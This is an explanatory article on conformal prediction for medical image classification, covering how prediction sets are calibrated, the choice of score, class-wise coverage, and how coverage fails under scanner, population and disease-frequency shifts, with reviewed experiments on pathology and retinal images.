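# Conformal prediction under distribution shift in medical image classification

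## How prediction sets are calibrated, and what a new hospital changes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a list of possible answers, called a prediction set. It makes the set just long enough to contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses. For a photograph of the retina, the possible answers might be the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The chosen rate is the nominal coverage, written 1−α, so a 90% target means α = 0.10. The empirical coverage is the share of prediction sets in a test sample that contain the true label.

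Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onward. It suits medicine because doctors already work with lists of possible diagnoses. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) drew on interviews with clinicians to describe two uses for prediction sets, ruling a condition in and ruling one out. Ruling out is riskier, because a set without "severe" is reassuring only if the sets contain the true label at the stated rate. That rate is guaranteed on the assumption that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and a new hospital can break that assumption.

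### Fixing the threshold

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay it out in steps that amount to this:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way and then leave it alone.
2. Take n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. For each one, compute a nonconformity score for its true label, a number that is high when the label fits the image badly according to the classifier.
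3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the threshold q (the half-brackets mean "round up").
4. For a new image, score every candidate label and admit each label whose score is q or less.

Calibration sets in medical work are often small. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* used 366 retinal photographs from an Indian eye hospital. For a set of that size and a 90% target, the threshold is the 331st smallest score, because (366 + 1) × 0.9 = 330.3, which is rounded up.

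### Three scores

The procedure does not specify which score to use, and three are common. Below, p(y) is the probability the classifier assigns to label y for a given image.

LAC, the simplest, is one minus that probability:

s(y) = 1 − p(y)

The rule of including every label whose probability reaches a single cut-off comes from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. They proved that when the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule with the same overall coverage gives smaller sets on average. Its weakness, as Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) pointed out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, is that the same cut-off applies to easy images, where one label has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where the probability is spread across several labels. The sets for hard images tend to miss the true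 label more often.

Their alternative is APS, for adaptive prediction sets. Rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities until the label in question is in the sum. If y is in place k,

s(y) = p₍₁₎ + p₍₂₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎

where p₍₁₎ is the largest probability, p₍₂₎ the next, and so on. (A randomised version counts only a random fraction of the last term, which keeps coverage from overshooting the target.)

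RAPS adds a penalty to labels far down the ranking:

s(y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎ + λ · max(0, k − k_reg)

The user sets both λ, the size of the penalty, and k_reg, the number of top-ranked labels exempt from it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the penalty in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes. The classifier ranks ImageNet's hundreds of improbable labels almost at random, so APS has to include many of them to keep its coverage. With one network and a 90% coverage target, the average set held 19 labels under APS and 2 under RAPS. Retinopathy grading has only five labels and almost no such tail of improbable ones, so RAPS is unlikely to shrink its sets as much.

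In this worked example, the classifier gives one retinal image probabilities of 0.05 for grade 0 (none), 0.10 for grade 1 (mild), 0.50 for grade 2 (moderate), 0.25 for grade 3 (severe) and 0.10 for grade 4 (proliferative). The RAPS column uses λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2. Grade 1 ranks ahead of grade 4 to break their tie.

| Grade | Probability | LAC score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
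| 0, none | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 1, mild | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2, moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, severe | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4, proliferative | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Suppose calibration gave a LAC threshold of 0.80, meaning that a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to be included in the prediction set. Only grades 2 and 3 score below the threshold, so the set is {2, 3} (moderate or severe). APS and RAPS would each need a separate threshold, calculated from their own calibration scores.

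None of the three formulas uses the order of the grades. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, the same LAC threshold would return {1, 3}, which includes mild and severe but skips moderate, a gap that makes little clinical sense. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) left LAC and APS out of several comparisons on medical images because of such gaps.

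### Why the coverage holds

The new image's set contains the true label exactly when that label's score is q or less. If the new case and the n calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, then the true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores (ties aside). The chance that it is among the lowest k is therefore k/(n+1). With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that chance is at least 1−α and exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1). For 366 calibration images and a 90% target, it is 331/367, or 90.2%.

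The coverage guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a retinal screening benchmark, sets built directly from the classifiers' raw probabilities all had poor coverage, from 11.80% to 37.33% in the best range reported and from 0% to 0.20% in the worst. Conformal calibration brought even the worst coverage close to the nominal target. A bad classifier needs larger sets to reach that target. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the limiting case, in which the scores are pure noise and each set is a random selection of labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but not useful.

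The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital draws only one, so its own coverage can differ from 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, long-run coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%. With 366 images, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. An empirical coverage of 88% at a new site is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anything there has changed.

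### Coverage for whom

The proof guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, show how little that can mean for one person. A doctor's statements could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

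The same thing happens between diseases, where the common class predictably does well at the expense of the rare one. Sadinle and colleagues set up a toy problem with two overlapping bell curves, one class making up 95% of cases and the other 5%. With a cut-off of 0.5 on the true class probability, overall coverage works out at about 96%, but it is 99% for the common class and 32% for the rare one, even though the probabilities are perfect.

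The same pattern appears in clinical images. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied APS to a dermatology collection with seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met its target, but the sets over-covered nevi, the ordinary moles that dominate the data, and under-covered every other class, including melanoma. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar gap. At an 80% target, one classifier's prediction sets covered 80.33% of all cases but 58.82% of those in a minority class. Adding augmented training data raised the minority figure to 69.05%, still well below the target.

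Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee at least 90% coverage for each individual image. When the inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed this for every possible distribution would have to return the full list of labels, as Sadinle and colleagues note. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% achieves this, but the predictions are very wide, and they proved that no method does essentially better. Medical papers still get this wrong. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that described conformal prediction as producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". The set does depend on the patient's image,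 but the 90% coverage is an average over the population.

A hospital can also get coverage within groups it names in advance, which is a stronger guarantee than average coverage but weaker than coverage for each individual patient. Mondrian calibration provides this by running the same procedure separately in each group. If the group is known when the image arrives, each patient gets the threshold of their own group. *Fair Conformal Predictors*, for example, calibrated a dermatology classifier by skin type. Grouping by diagnosis is harder because nobody knows the true class of a new image. The hospital therefore computes a threshold q_y from the calibration images of each class y, and includes a candidate label y in the prediction set when s(y) ≤ q_y. The rank argument then applies within each class and gives class-conditional coverage, which is at least 1−α among the true cases of severe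 retinopathy, among the healthy, and within every other class.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each group on 2,428 retinal photographs. Instead of plain coverage, it measured an average penalty that grows with the distance between the true grade and the nearest grade in the set, with a target of 0.10. In the severe group, the penalty was 0.208 with a single threshold, about twice the target, and 0.036 with separate thresholds. The drop is large enough to take seriously, even though the comparison redrew calibration and test images from one fixed pool and nobody has verified that none of them were used to train the classifier.

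Mondrian calibration requires labelled images of every class, including the rare classes for which a hospital has the fewest. In the Indian collection above, severe retinopathy made up about 5% of the training photographs, so 366 calibration images would contain about 19 severe ones. The threshold for "severe" would then be the 18th of 19 scores, and its coverage would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With a 90% target and fewer than nine images of a class, position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ lies beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and the label goes into every set. Mehrtens and colleagues add that anyone who has many labelled images of rare conditions should consider whether the images would be more useful for training the classifier.

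### Coverage and set size

That last case, where a label goes into every set, shows why coverage alone means little. A method that returns all five grades for every patient has 100% coverage. Reports of coverage therefore also need to include set size, either as the average number of labels or as the share of sets with only one.

Prediction sets are hardest to make useful in two-class tasks, such as tumour or no tumour. Only three non-empty sets are possible, and the one containing both labels gives no information. Mehrtens and colleagues compare two ways of reaching 90% coverage. In both, 10% of patients get a single wrong label. In the first, 80% get a single correct label and 10% get both labels, while in the second, the remaining 90% all get both. The second is useless, but conformal calibration does not inherently favour the first. When the researchers merged the seven skin conditions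 into benign and malignant, the division that matters most for treatment, most sets at high coverage levels contained both labels.

LAC can also produce empty sets when the classes are easy to separate relative to the coverage the user asked for. If a two-class model is right 97% of the time and the target is 90%, LAC can only get down to 90% coverage by giving some images no label. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either filling in the classifier's top choice or lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty. Both raise coverage above the target, which is harmless.

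The 90% coverage guarantee does not apply to single-label sets alone, so a hospital that acts only on those sets and sends the rest to a specialist cannot rely on it. In the dermatology data, single-label sets had higher coverage than the average, but the method does not ensure this.

### What a new hospital changes

For example, a second hospital might use the classifier with the LAC threshold still at 0.80. For one photograph, the classifier gives grades 0 to 4 the probabilities 0.03, 0.25, 0.55, 0.12 and 0.05, so the prediction set is {1, 2}. The patient's true grade is 3, which is excluded because its probability of 0.12 gives it a score of 0.88, above the threshold.

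Misses like this one happened at the first hospital too, at a rate of about one in ten, which is what calibration arranged. The question is how often they happen now. Once the threshold is frozen, coverage at the new site is simply the share of its images whose true label scores 0.80 or less. If the classifier is less sure of the truth there, and a quarter of the true labels score above 0.80, coverage is 75%. The rank argument fails at its one assumption: the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in any place, because scores from the new hospital crowd towards the top. (If the new images were easier, coverage would rise above 90% instead.)

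The set {1, 2} looks like any other two-label set. A nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits an image according to the classifier, and a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image from an unfamiliar camera. Jessica lists as a common misreading the belief that the score identifies images unlike the training data. Good coverage at the original hospital doesn't show that coverage will hold at a new one either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied tabular business data, not images, split in time around COVID-19. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on the validation data and from 12% to 100% on the later data.

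The possible remedies depend on what has changed between the hospitals. Here, X is the image and Y is the label. The source is the hospital that supplied the training and calibration data, and the target is the new hospital.

**Covariate shift** means that the mix of images changes while the probability of each label given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. The usual clinical cause is a different patient population. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a brain or body MRI model calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, then used where 95% of patients are adults. If only the age mix differs, separate thresholds for infants and adults are enough. In general, one must weight each calibration score by how much more common its image is at the target than at the source.

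**Label shift** means that the frequency of each disease changes while the images that each disease produces, P(X|Y), stay the same. This can happen when a model moves from a screening programme, where most eyes are healthy, to a referral clinic, where most are not. Overall coverage is the average of the class coverages weighted by class frequency, so it can change even when coverage within each class does not. If the sets cover 94% of healthy eyes and 74% of diseased ones, overall coverage is 90% when 80% of patients are healthy, but 84% when half are. This is a second reason to want Mondrian calibration. If every class has coverage of at least 90%, so does any mixture of them.

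**A change in the label given the image** means that the same photograph would receive a different label at the new hospital. New grading rules or different readers can cause this. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists agreed on grades face to face, three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist then looked for a likely explanation for every disagreement between the two panels. A prediction set that contains one panel's grade may not contain the other's. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), Castro, Walker and Glocker see no clear general solution to such a change without assumptions about its mechanism, and expect that part of the data may need relabeling.

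A new scanner, the case people think of first, fits these definitions badly. Castro and colleagues give it a separate category, acquisition shift, with the example of a model trained on 3-tesla research scans that then has to read scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Such a change can alter P(Y|X) as well as the images, so it is not always covariate shift. If the weaker machine blurs small lesions away, for example, a clean-looking image that meant "healthy" at the source means "healthy, or a small lesion" at the target. This is not pure label shift either, because each disease now produces different images. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term conditional shift where P(X|Y) changes, which would also cover a disease that takes a different form in another population.

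Castro and colleagues suggest predicting the kind of shift by asking whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so the disease causes the image, and differences in disease frequency are the natural concern. If a reader assigned the label by looking at the image, an edit could change it, so the image causes the label, and the shifts to look for are differences in population and grading habits. Retinopathy grades are often read from photographs in this way, which makes label shift harder to justify for them than for biopsy-proven melanoma.

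Real pairs of datasets rarely differ in only one way. *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy* (2021) describes two public collections of retinal photographs, EyePACS and Messidor-2. Among gradable images, 74.1% in EyePACS show no retinopathy, compared with 58.3% in Messidor-2, and the share of severe cases is 2.2% in EyePACS and 4.3% in Messidor-2. One person graded each EyePACS image, while three retina specialists discussed the Messidor-2 grades until they agreed. If coverage falls between two such collections, we cannot tell from the drop alone whether it was caused by the difference in disease frequency or the difference in grading.

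The word "adaptive" has two senses in this literature, which causes confusion. Adaptive prediction sets (APS), defined by the formula above, are larger for harder images, but their threshold stays fixed. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction Through Input Transformations*, by Jang and Lee, uses the word in this sense. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the threshold each time a case's true label arrives. Only ACI responds to shift. APS with a fixed threshold relies on exchangeability as much as LAC does, so choosing it doesn't protect a hospital against the effects of a new scanner. In the COVID-19 data, ACI restored marginal coverage under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

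## Controlled experiments: changing the scanner or the disease frequency

The two retinal collections described earlier differ in both disease frequency and grading, and a change of scanner can also bring a change of patients. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) used 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. Cirrhosis made up 38% of cases on the first scanner, 61% on the second and 52% on the third, where only five patients had no substantial fibrosis. If prediction sets calibrated on the first two scanners lost coverage on the third, the cause could be its weaker magnet, its different mix of patients, or neither. In 115 examinations, the researchers' own software had produced an empty crop instead of the liver. They noticed only because one model's score for detecting cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726 with that scanner's images in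 the training data and 0.171 without them, when guessing would score 0.5.

A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so it can show that a particular change is enough to break coverage. Only a few such experiments exist for conformal prediction on medical images.

### The same slides on two scanners

An early large demonstration, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), used prostate biopsies from a screening trial of men aged 50 to 69 in Stockholm. Its main system was trained on 6,951 scanned slides and calibrated on another 837. Neural networks analysed small patches of each slide, and a further model combined the results into a probability of cancer for the whole slide. The calibration was Mondrian, with one threshold for benign tissue and another for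 cancer.

The trial had used two makes of scanner, Aperio and Hamamatsu, and 449 slides had been scanned on both. The two images of each slide therefore shared the same tissue, stain and pathologist's diagnosis. The researchers trained a version of the system on 2,152 images, all from Aperio scanners, then tested it on the 449 slides. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training on 4,078 Hamamatsu images.

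Coverage held when the training and test images came from the same scanner and failed when they came from different ones. When the system trained on Aperio images was tested on Hamamatsu images, its prediction sets missed the true label more often than the user's chosen error rate allowed, whatever that rate was. Olsson and colleagues show this as a curve and don't report the coverage at specific targets such as 90%.

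They also compared the calibration and test predictions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The predictions did not differ significantly when the test slides came from the same scanner, but they did when the slides came from the other one. The non-significant result is stronger evidence of no change than such results usually are, because the same number of slides was enough to detect the change of scanner.

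The patients, laboratory and diagnosis stayed the same, so the scanner's effect on the image was enough to invalidate the prediction sets. The size of the loss is less clear, and even a published figure would not apply to a working hospital, because the experiment deliberately withheld one scanner's images from training. A sensible developer would include both scanners, as the main system did. A network already trained on images from several scanners would probably lose less on a new one.

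### Outside laboratories and unusual tissue

Olsson and colleagues then tested the main system on slides from outside the trial, where several things changed together. One set had 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital, with a different laboratory and scanner but the same pathologist assigning the grades. The other had 1,220 slides from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where the local pathology department did the grading as well. Calibration failed on both. (Fewer than 50 slides were enough to detect each failure, including the one caused by the scanner alone.)

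The frequency of cancer also differed, with benign slides making up 56% of the calibration set, 33% of the Karolinska set and 71% of the Stavanger set. Separate thresholds for benign and cancer should keep that difference from affecting coverage within each class, but the cancer class contains five grades. In the published counts, the lowest grade accounted for 48% of cancers in the calibration set, 29% at Karolinska and 57% in Stavanger. If low-grade cancers are harder to tell from benign tissue, coverage of cancers would change with the mix of grades even with an identical scanner and stain. The two outside sets confirm that coverage can fail at a new hospital, but they can't show how much of the failure is due to the scanner, the laboratory or the patients.

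A further test changed the tissue, using 179 biopsies with rare kinds of cancer or with benign growths that resemble cancer, at a nominal coverage of 99.9%. Of the prediction sets, 80% contained both labels, compared with 22% on ordinary slides from the trial, which is largely the desired response. Three sets missed the true label, whereas the system without conformal prediction made 44 errors. But those three are 1.7% of the sets, well above the 0.1% that the nominal level allows.

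The size of the calibration set explains part of that gap. Under the threshold rule given earlier, 99.9% coverage within a class requires at least 999 calibration images of that class. The study had only 471 benign and 366 cancerous slides, so the rule would have put both labels in every set. The study instead left out a label when the proportion of calibration slides with more extreme scores was too small, and that proportion can be zero. With this method, the strongest guarantee from the rank argument is that a new cancer will fit worse than all 366 calibration cancers no more than once in 367 times, or 0.27%. On the ordinary test slides, the system missed one cancer in 354, or 0.28%. The 99.9% level therefore slightly overstates coverage even without any shift, although three misses among the unusual biopsies are still more than chance would easily explain.

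### Lymph-node patches from two other centres

Mehrtens and colleagues, whose study first appeared at a 2023 workshop, used the same classifiers to test the effects of a new centre and a new disease frequency separately. The classifiers had to decide whether a small square of tissue, called a patch, contained tumour. The patches came from a version of CAMELYON17, a public collection of lymph-node slides, with 50 slides from five medical centres. They trained five networks on patches from three of the centres, calibrated APS on ten different sets of 1,000 patches for each network, and averaged the results.

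Coverage met its target on new patches from the three familiar centres but not on patches from the other two. The paper again gives curves without the numbers behind them. The curves begin at 97.56%, the classifiers' accuracy on the familiar centres, so they show results for very high targets and give little information about the 90% target that most studies use.

Changing the centre is less precise than changing only the scanner, because the scanner, the laboratory and the patients can all change at once. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that the five centres are all in the Netherlands and used three types of scanner between them. The experiment shows that coverage fails at these two centres, but not which difference causes the failure.

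Mehrtens and colleagues then recalibrated using 1,000 labelled patches from the two new centres, computing a new threshold without retraining the networks. Coverage returned to its target, as the theory predicts when the calibration and test patches come from the same source. Recalibration does not make the classifier more accurate, though. If accuracy has fallen at the new centres, more prediction sets have to contain both labels to maintain coverage, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

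The result may also be too optimistic, because the thousand patches come from a handful of slides and the paper doesn't mention keeping each patient's patches on one side of the split. When Pritha and colleagues compared ways of splitting another sample of CAMELYON17 patches, accuracy was higher if patches from one patient appeared in both training and testing, although the effect was slight for two networks designed for pathology. Calibration could benefit in a similar way. The experiment supports recalibration for more patches from the same slides, but it is weaker evidence that recalibration works for new patients.

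### Why a change in frequency is enough

In their other experiment, Mehrtens and colleagues resampled the test patches from the three familiar centres to make tumours more or less common. Coverage missed its target, even though the images came from the same slides and scanners and each kind of tissue looked the same as before.

The reason is that marginal coverage weights each class by its frequency, as described earlier. With two classes, benign and malignant,

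coverage = (1 − π) · c_b + π · c_m

where π is the share of malignant cases, c_b is the coverage among benign cases and c_m the coverage among malignant ones. Suppose the sets cover 95% of benign cases and 60% of malignant ones. If 10% of cases are malignant, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, and a 90% target looks safe. If 40% are malignant, it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. The classifier, the threshold and the appearance of both diseases are the same in the two settings.

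The change in coverage equals the change in disease frequency times the difference in coverage between the classes, here 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Frequency therefore affects coverage only when coverage differs between the classes. With the difference here, coverage drops below 90% when more than one case in seven is malignant.

A good overall figure is compatible with a very large gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, derive the worst case. If overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then coverage of a class with frequency π is only certain to be at least

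1 − α/π

or zero if that is negative. The bound describes a situation in which every miss falls on that class. For a class that makes up 22.8% of cases and a 90% target, it is 56.1%. For a class that makes up 10% or less, it is zero, so the sets could omit the disease from every patient who has it and still meet the target.

The same reasoning limits how far a change in frequency can reduce overall coverage. The miss rate can grow by no more than the largest factor by which any class has become more common. If malignant cases go from 10% to 40%, a 10% miss rate can at worst become 40%. (Weighted calibration for changed disease frequency uses these same ratios as its weights.)

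Li and colleagues came close to this extreme in practice, with a model that used clinical data rather than images to predict death within two years from lung cancer. After they adjusted its probabilities to the death rate in a new cohort and calibrated on that cohort, overall coverage was 91.0%, but coverage among the patients who died was 61.0%. Since 22.8% of the cohort died, coverage among the survivors must have been close to 100%. In a clinic where half the patients die, the same class coverages would give an overall coverage of about 80%. These figures are rough because they are averages over repeated splits of only 123 patients.

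The class gaps already described on medical images also imply that coverage falls when under-covered classes become more common. In the skin-lesion experiment by Mehrtens and colleagues, which used 500 calibration images and networks with 77.76% accuracy, the sets over-covered nevi and under-covered melanoma, so coverage should fall at a clinic that sees more melanomas and fewer nevi. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, the classifier with the under-covered minority class would lose at least two percentage points of overall coverage if that class's share of cases grew by ten percentage points. A second classifier in the same paper had a wider gap, with only 44.12% coverage of the minority class against an 80% target.

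A change in disease frequency can also raise coverage above its target, which is safe but makes the prediction sets larger than necessary. This happened with one change in the class mix in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). Resampling the calibration data to match the new mix lowered coverage to 89.6% and shrank the largest prediction set from 9 labels to 5.

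Experiments confirm that Mondrian (class-wise) calibration protects against a change in class frequencies when each class still looks the same. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) tested this on small everyday photographs. The calibration set was 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, and each test batch contained two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage could fall far short of the target with pooled calibration but stayed on target with class-wise calibration. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, likewise found that class-wise thresholds gave close to nominal coverage in every class when only the frequencies changed.

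Class-wise thresholds protect much less when the images change, as with the prostate slides. Han and colleagues tested this on corrupted everyday photographs from 100 classes, with a 90% coverage target. A single threshold covered 83.8% of images overall and 38.7% in the worst class. Class-wise thresholds raised coverage in the worst class to 66.9%, but overall coverage was still only 82.4%, and the average prediction set grew from 2.56 to 3.61 labels.

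### Degrading images by known amounts

Artificial corruption allows finer control than a paired-scanner experiment, which compares two machines, because the experimenter can add noise or blur to an image in steps and measure coverage at each step. These experiments usually use ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) applied three of the corruptions (random noise, JPEG compression and motion blur) to three models that classify images by matching them with text. The target was 90% coverage, and the score was APS. Averaged over the three corruptions, coverage fell from 90.5% at severity 1 to 86.6% at severity 5 for the first model, from 88.4% to 75.6% for the second, and from 88.5% to 70.0% for the third. The loss ranged from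 about 4 points to more than 18, even though the images were damaged by the same amount for each model. JPEG compression reduced coverage less than noise, which at its worst left the third model with 53% coverage.

The choice of score mattered even more. Under strong corruption, APS sets grew to an average of between 146 and 271 labels, while LAC coverage dropped to between 15% and 32%. Noise tends to spread the classifier's probability over many labels. Fewer labels then reach LAC's fixed cut-off, so its sets shrink and are sometimes empty, while APS can add many labels before their total probability reaches its threshold.

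*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) reports the empty sets separately. It calibrated on clean ImageNet photographs and tested on corrupted ones. The last column below shows the percentage of images that received at least one label but not the right one, calculated by subtracting the percentages of covered images and empty sets from 100%.

| Corruption | Severity | Coverage | Empty sets | Non-empty sets without the true label |
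|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Brightness | 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Defocus blur | 3 | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Contrast | 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast | 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

A user who sees an empty set can tell that something is wrong, but a set with one or two labels, all of them wrong, gives no warning. Such sets were more common at contrast severity 3 than at severity 5, where three quarters of the images received no label. Moderately degraded images could therefore be more dangerous in a hospital than severely degraded ones.

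These percentages should not be applied to medical images, because the effect of larger sets depends on the number of classes. With a thousand classes, an APS set can grow a hundredfold and still omit the true label, but in a task with only two labels, tumour and no tumour, a set that grows to include both always contains it. Retinopathy grading, with five classes, falls between these two cases.

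Two benchmarks offer suitable medical images. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides corruptions at five severities for a range of medical datasets, including pathology, chest, skin and retinal images, and matches the corruptions to each kind of image. MediMeta-C, described in *When medical AI meets messy reality* from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, applies seven corruptions at five severities to five kinds of medical image. Its developers found that some of the models with the best results on clean images lost much of their accuracy under mild corruption. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of conformal coverage on either benchmark, or on any other graded corruption of medical images.

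Such a test would need little extra labelling, because a corrupted image keeps the label of the clean one unless the damage hides the disease. A developer could calibrate on clean retinal photographs, blur the test images in steps and record the coverage of each grade. To estimate the expected loss at a particular hospital from these results, the developer would also need to know how often that hospital's cameras produce each degree of blur, which a severity scale from 1 to 5 does not show.

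## External validation: calibrated in one place, tested in another

Controlled experiments show that a new scanner or a new disease frequency is enough to break coverage, but not how much coverage a move between two actual clinics would cost. The direct way to find out is to calibrate on one clinical dataset, carry the classifier and its threshold to another without changing either, and count the prediction sets that contain the true label. Few studies of medical images have done this. (Some "external validations" are easier tests. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, for example, recalibrated on 1,000 images from the outside dataset before testing on it.)

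### Retinopathy grading in two outside collections

The most detailed test is in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, which Umar Hasan, Muhammad Ali Nayeem and Turki Alghamdi published in August 2026. They trained classifiers on 2,930 photographs from APTOS 2019, a public collection from an Indian eye hospital, calibrated on 366 others (the calibration set used as an example earlier) and kept a further 366 for an internal test. They then applied the same thresholds to 455 photographs in IDRiD, from an Indian eye clinic, and to 1,744 in Messidor-2.

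The table gives their results on APTOS and IDRiD at a 90% target for two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50. Each figure is an average over five training runs. The ordinal score, explained below, returns only adjacent grades.

| Network | Score | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Labels per set, IDRiD | Coverage of severe cases, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | LAC | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.39 | 30.2% |
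| EfficientNet-B0 | APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.65 | 43.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RAPS | 91.7% | 66.9% | 1.48 | 33.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 1.87 | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | LAC | 91.7% | 68.4% | 1.66 | 45.2% |
| ResNet-50 | APS | 95.4% | 81.4% | 2.34 | 63.6% |
| ResNet-50 | RAPS | 92.9% | 72.3% | 1.89 | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinal | 95.8% | 85.8% | 2.47 | 88.3% |

Every combination met the target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD. With 455 test images, chance could explain a shortfall of a few percentage points, but not one of 24. The prediction sets were larger on IDRiD, increasing from an average of 1.20 labels to 1.39 with EfficientNet-B0 and LAC. The classifier was therefore somewhat less confident on IDRiD, but the sets grew far too little to offset its additional errors.

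A developer who needs 90% coverage might set the target at 95% to leave a margin. With ResNet-50, coverage on IDRiD would then have reached 90% for APS (90.7%) and the ordinal score (93.9%), but not for LAC or RAPS. With EfficientNet-B0, it would have been at most 85.5% for any of the four scores. The developer could not have learned from the APTOS results which network needed the bigger margin.

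APS lost less coverage than LAC with both networks but produced larger sets. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, saw the same pattern in everyday photographs. Across 17 large pretrained models, APS held its coverage best under shift while its sets grew. They also found that vision transformers lost less coverage than convolutional networks, an older design. The retinal results don't show this advantage. With APS and a 90% target, a vision transformer covered 41.6% of the severe cases in IDRiD, slightly less than EfficientNet-B0 and much less than ResNet-50.

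Hasan and colleagues tested only the vision transformer on Messidor-2. With APS and again a 90% target, its coverage was 92.0% on APTOS and 63.2% on Messidor-2. At a 95% target, coverage on Messidor-2 was 71.4%. Coverage at the 90% target also varied more across the five training runs on Messidor-2, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 on APTOS. Classifiers with similar coverage at the first hospital can therefore have very different coverage at the second, and a hospital normally uses only one of them.

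Expected calibration error, a common check on a classifier's probabilities, would not have revealed the problem. It measures the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The vision transformer's calibration error improved slightly, from 0.150 on APTOS to 0.137 on Messidor-2, while its coverage fell by 29 percentage points.

### The severe cases

The results for severe retinopathy, in the last column of the table, are more worrying than the overall figures. With LAC and EfficientNet-B0, the prediction sets left out the true grade for about 70% of severe cases. These cases made up 18% of IDRiD but 38% of the misses, by a rough count from the published percentages. Coverage of the other four grades together was also only about 74%, so severe cases do not account for the whole failure.

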